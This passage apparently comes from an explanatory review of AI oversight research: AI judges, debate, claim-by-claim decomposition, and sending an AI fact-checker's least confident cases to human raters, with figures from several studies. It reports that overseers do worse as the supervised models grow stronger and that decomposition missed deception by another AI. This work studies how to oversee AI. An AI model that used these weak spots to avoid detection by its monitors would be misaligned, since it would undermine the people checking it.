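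Judges did not always have to be good at the task to benefit. Both puzzle judges benefited even though they could solve few of the puzzles themselves. Among the three programming pairings, however, only the judge that solved the most problems on its own (65%) benefited.

Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others that examined larger gaps in ability by comparing four oversight games between weaker and stronger models. For a given gap, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but in every game it succeeded less often as the other model grew stronger.

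### Does splitting an answer help an AI judge?

An AI judge can also decompose an answer itself and check it claim by claim. Unlike a human judge, it doesn't get bored or need the steps to be easy to read, so if decomposition helps anywhere, we might expect it to help here. But a fair test has to compare this method with having the same judge, given equally good instructions, evaluate the whole answer.

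Results are mixed on whether AI judges are more accurate when they check each claim in an answer separately. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared this approach with judging the whole answer at once, using four AI judges and matched instructions. The task was to decide whether a reference text supports an answer. On one set of questions, judging the whole answer was 7 to 16 points more accurate for every judge, and on another it was 2 to 7 points more accurate. On a third, checking each claim was at least as accurate for every judge and significantly more accurate for two of them.

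One possible reason is that a judge who checks only the claims in an answer won't notice what the answer leaves out. In the simple model of checking steps, this flaw appears in none of the listed steps, and a better judge can't make up for it.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports a broader comparison, in which an AI looked for signs of misbehavior by other AI systems. The best approach using several smaller questions did no better than the best approach using a single question, with a median difference of zero across tests. The researchers picked each approach on one half of the data and scored it on the other. Otherwise, trying many ways of splitting a question and reporting the best one would make decomposition look better than it is.

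Decomposition did better in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (2026), where an AI checked 305 database queries written to answer users' questions. Of these, 243 were wrong and 62 were right.

| Method | Wrong queries rejected | Right queries rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole query | 61 | 6 | 15 |
| "Whole × *k*" | 83 | 6 | 24 |
| Decomposed query | 97 | 8 | 27 |

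Splitting the query raised discrimination by 12 points over a single check of the whole. "Whole × *k*", which presumably repeats that check several times, achieved most of that gain, so much of the benefit may come from giving the judge more attempts rather than from making the questions smaller.

Adding decomposition to a method that runs the queries raised accuracy from 70.5% to 77.0%, but only because four out of five queries were wrong and the combined method rejected more of them. It also rejected 46 of the 62 correct queries, so its discrimination between correct and wrong queries fell from 24 points to 16.

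Splitting an answer only helps an AI judge use the knowledge it already has. If the judge has more knowledge than any expert, its verdicts could be better than theirs, but experts would have trouble checking this.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

People and AI models can also divide the questions between them. This is useful if they make different mistakes, because each can take the questions the other is more likely to get wrong. Researchers call this human–AI complementarity.

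Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence on each, and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The researchers took the most common verdict as its answer and the level of agreement as its confidence.

The AI got 87.7% of the sentences right, and a majority vote of online workers got 80.6% right. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it got only 60.5% right, while the workers got 71.3%. Giving just those sentences to the workers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cutoff partly because it gave one of the best results, so the true gain may be slightly smaller.

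Separate groups of workers then saw different parts of the AI's output for the doubtful sentences. Workers who saw only search results and quotes from the web were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those without help. When workers also saw the AI's list of claims and its reasoning about each, the improvement over no help was no longer statistically significant. The claims and reasoning didn't improve on the search results and quotes alone, though this doesn't prove that they did any harm.

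The harm was clearer when workers saw the AI's verdicts. Given the evidence, reasoning and verdicts, workers were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but were significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. Evidence alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Showing workers two opposing AI arguments, a kind of one-turn debate, didn't help.

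Workers with the evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%, but they did so in a later round open to people who had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In a final round, unaided workers individually judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Sending the doubtful cases to these unaided workers gave a combined accuracy of 90.3%.

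By then, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output made workers significantly less accurate. This is the reverse of expertise-dependent benefit, since the help stopped working as people became more skilled. Practice at checking facts differs from expertise in medicine or law, and the rounds also differed in other ways. Still, these results are some of the better evidence on the question, because the researchers measured how well people did without help in each round.

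### Do the gains hold on other tasks?

Rishub Jain later led a project outside Google DeepMind that tried the same approach on nine sets of questions, including difficult science, long stories and attempts at deception. In that project, Xu and colleagues found almost no benefit. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the best combination of AI and people was right on 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence gave little indication of which ones. The study was far too small to detect a difference of 0.4 percentage points reliably.

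Its results for decomposition varied widely. When the AI split the questions it was least sure of into subtasks and passed some of them to people, accuracy rose by 25 points on long stories and by 10 on fact-finding questions, but fell by almost 42 on graduate-level science. The test covered only 122 questions across eight of the sets, so a few answers could produce any of these changes. People also contributed very little to the gain on stories, because the AI passed them only 0.5% of the subtasks.

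On the three tests of deception, decomposition got every question wrong. In one case, the AI had to help people decide whether another AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening. It split the gardening advice into subtasks, but none of them covered whether the other AI was being deceptive. Careful answers to every subtask could not have fixed this omission. Participants could also do the whole task quite well. Without help, their majority vote was right 83% of the time on one of the deception tests, slightly better than the AI.

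In a follow-up with Jain on tasks closer to AI safety, Shi and colleagues found more to gain from involving people. On 12.7% of the items, people were right and the AI was wrong. Mistakes also overlapped less between people and an AI than between two AI models, which is a good reason to keep people involved even when a second model would be cheaper.

Those differences were hard to use. Assisted raters were worse than unassisted ones at catching the AI's errors, and they often had little left to do. On questions about different cultures, the AI had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. On detailed plans that were unsafe, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 84.9% with subtasks. The researchers also tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and measures of confidence to decide whose answer to use. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points worse than always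 using the more accurate of the two.

A perfect rule for choosing between the people's answers and the AI's would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. On the remaining 22% of items, both were wrong.
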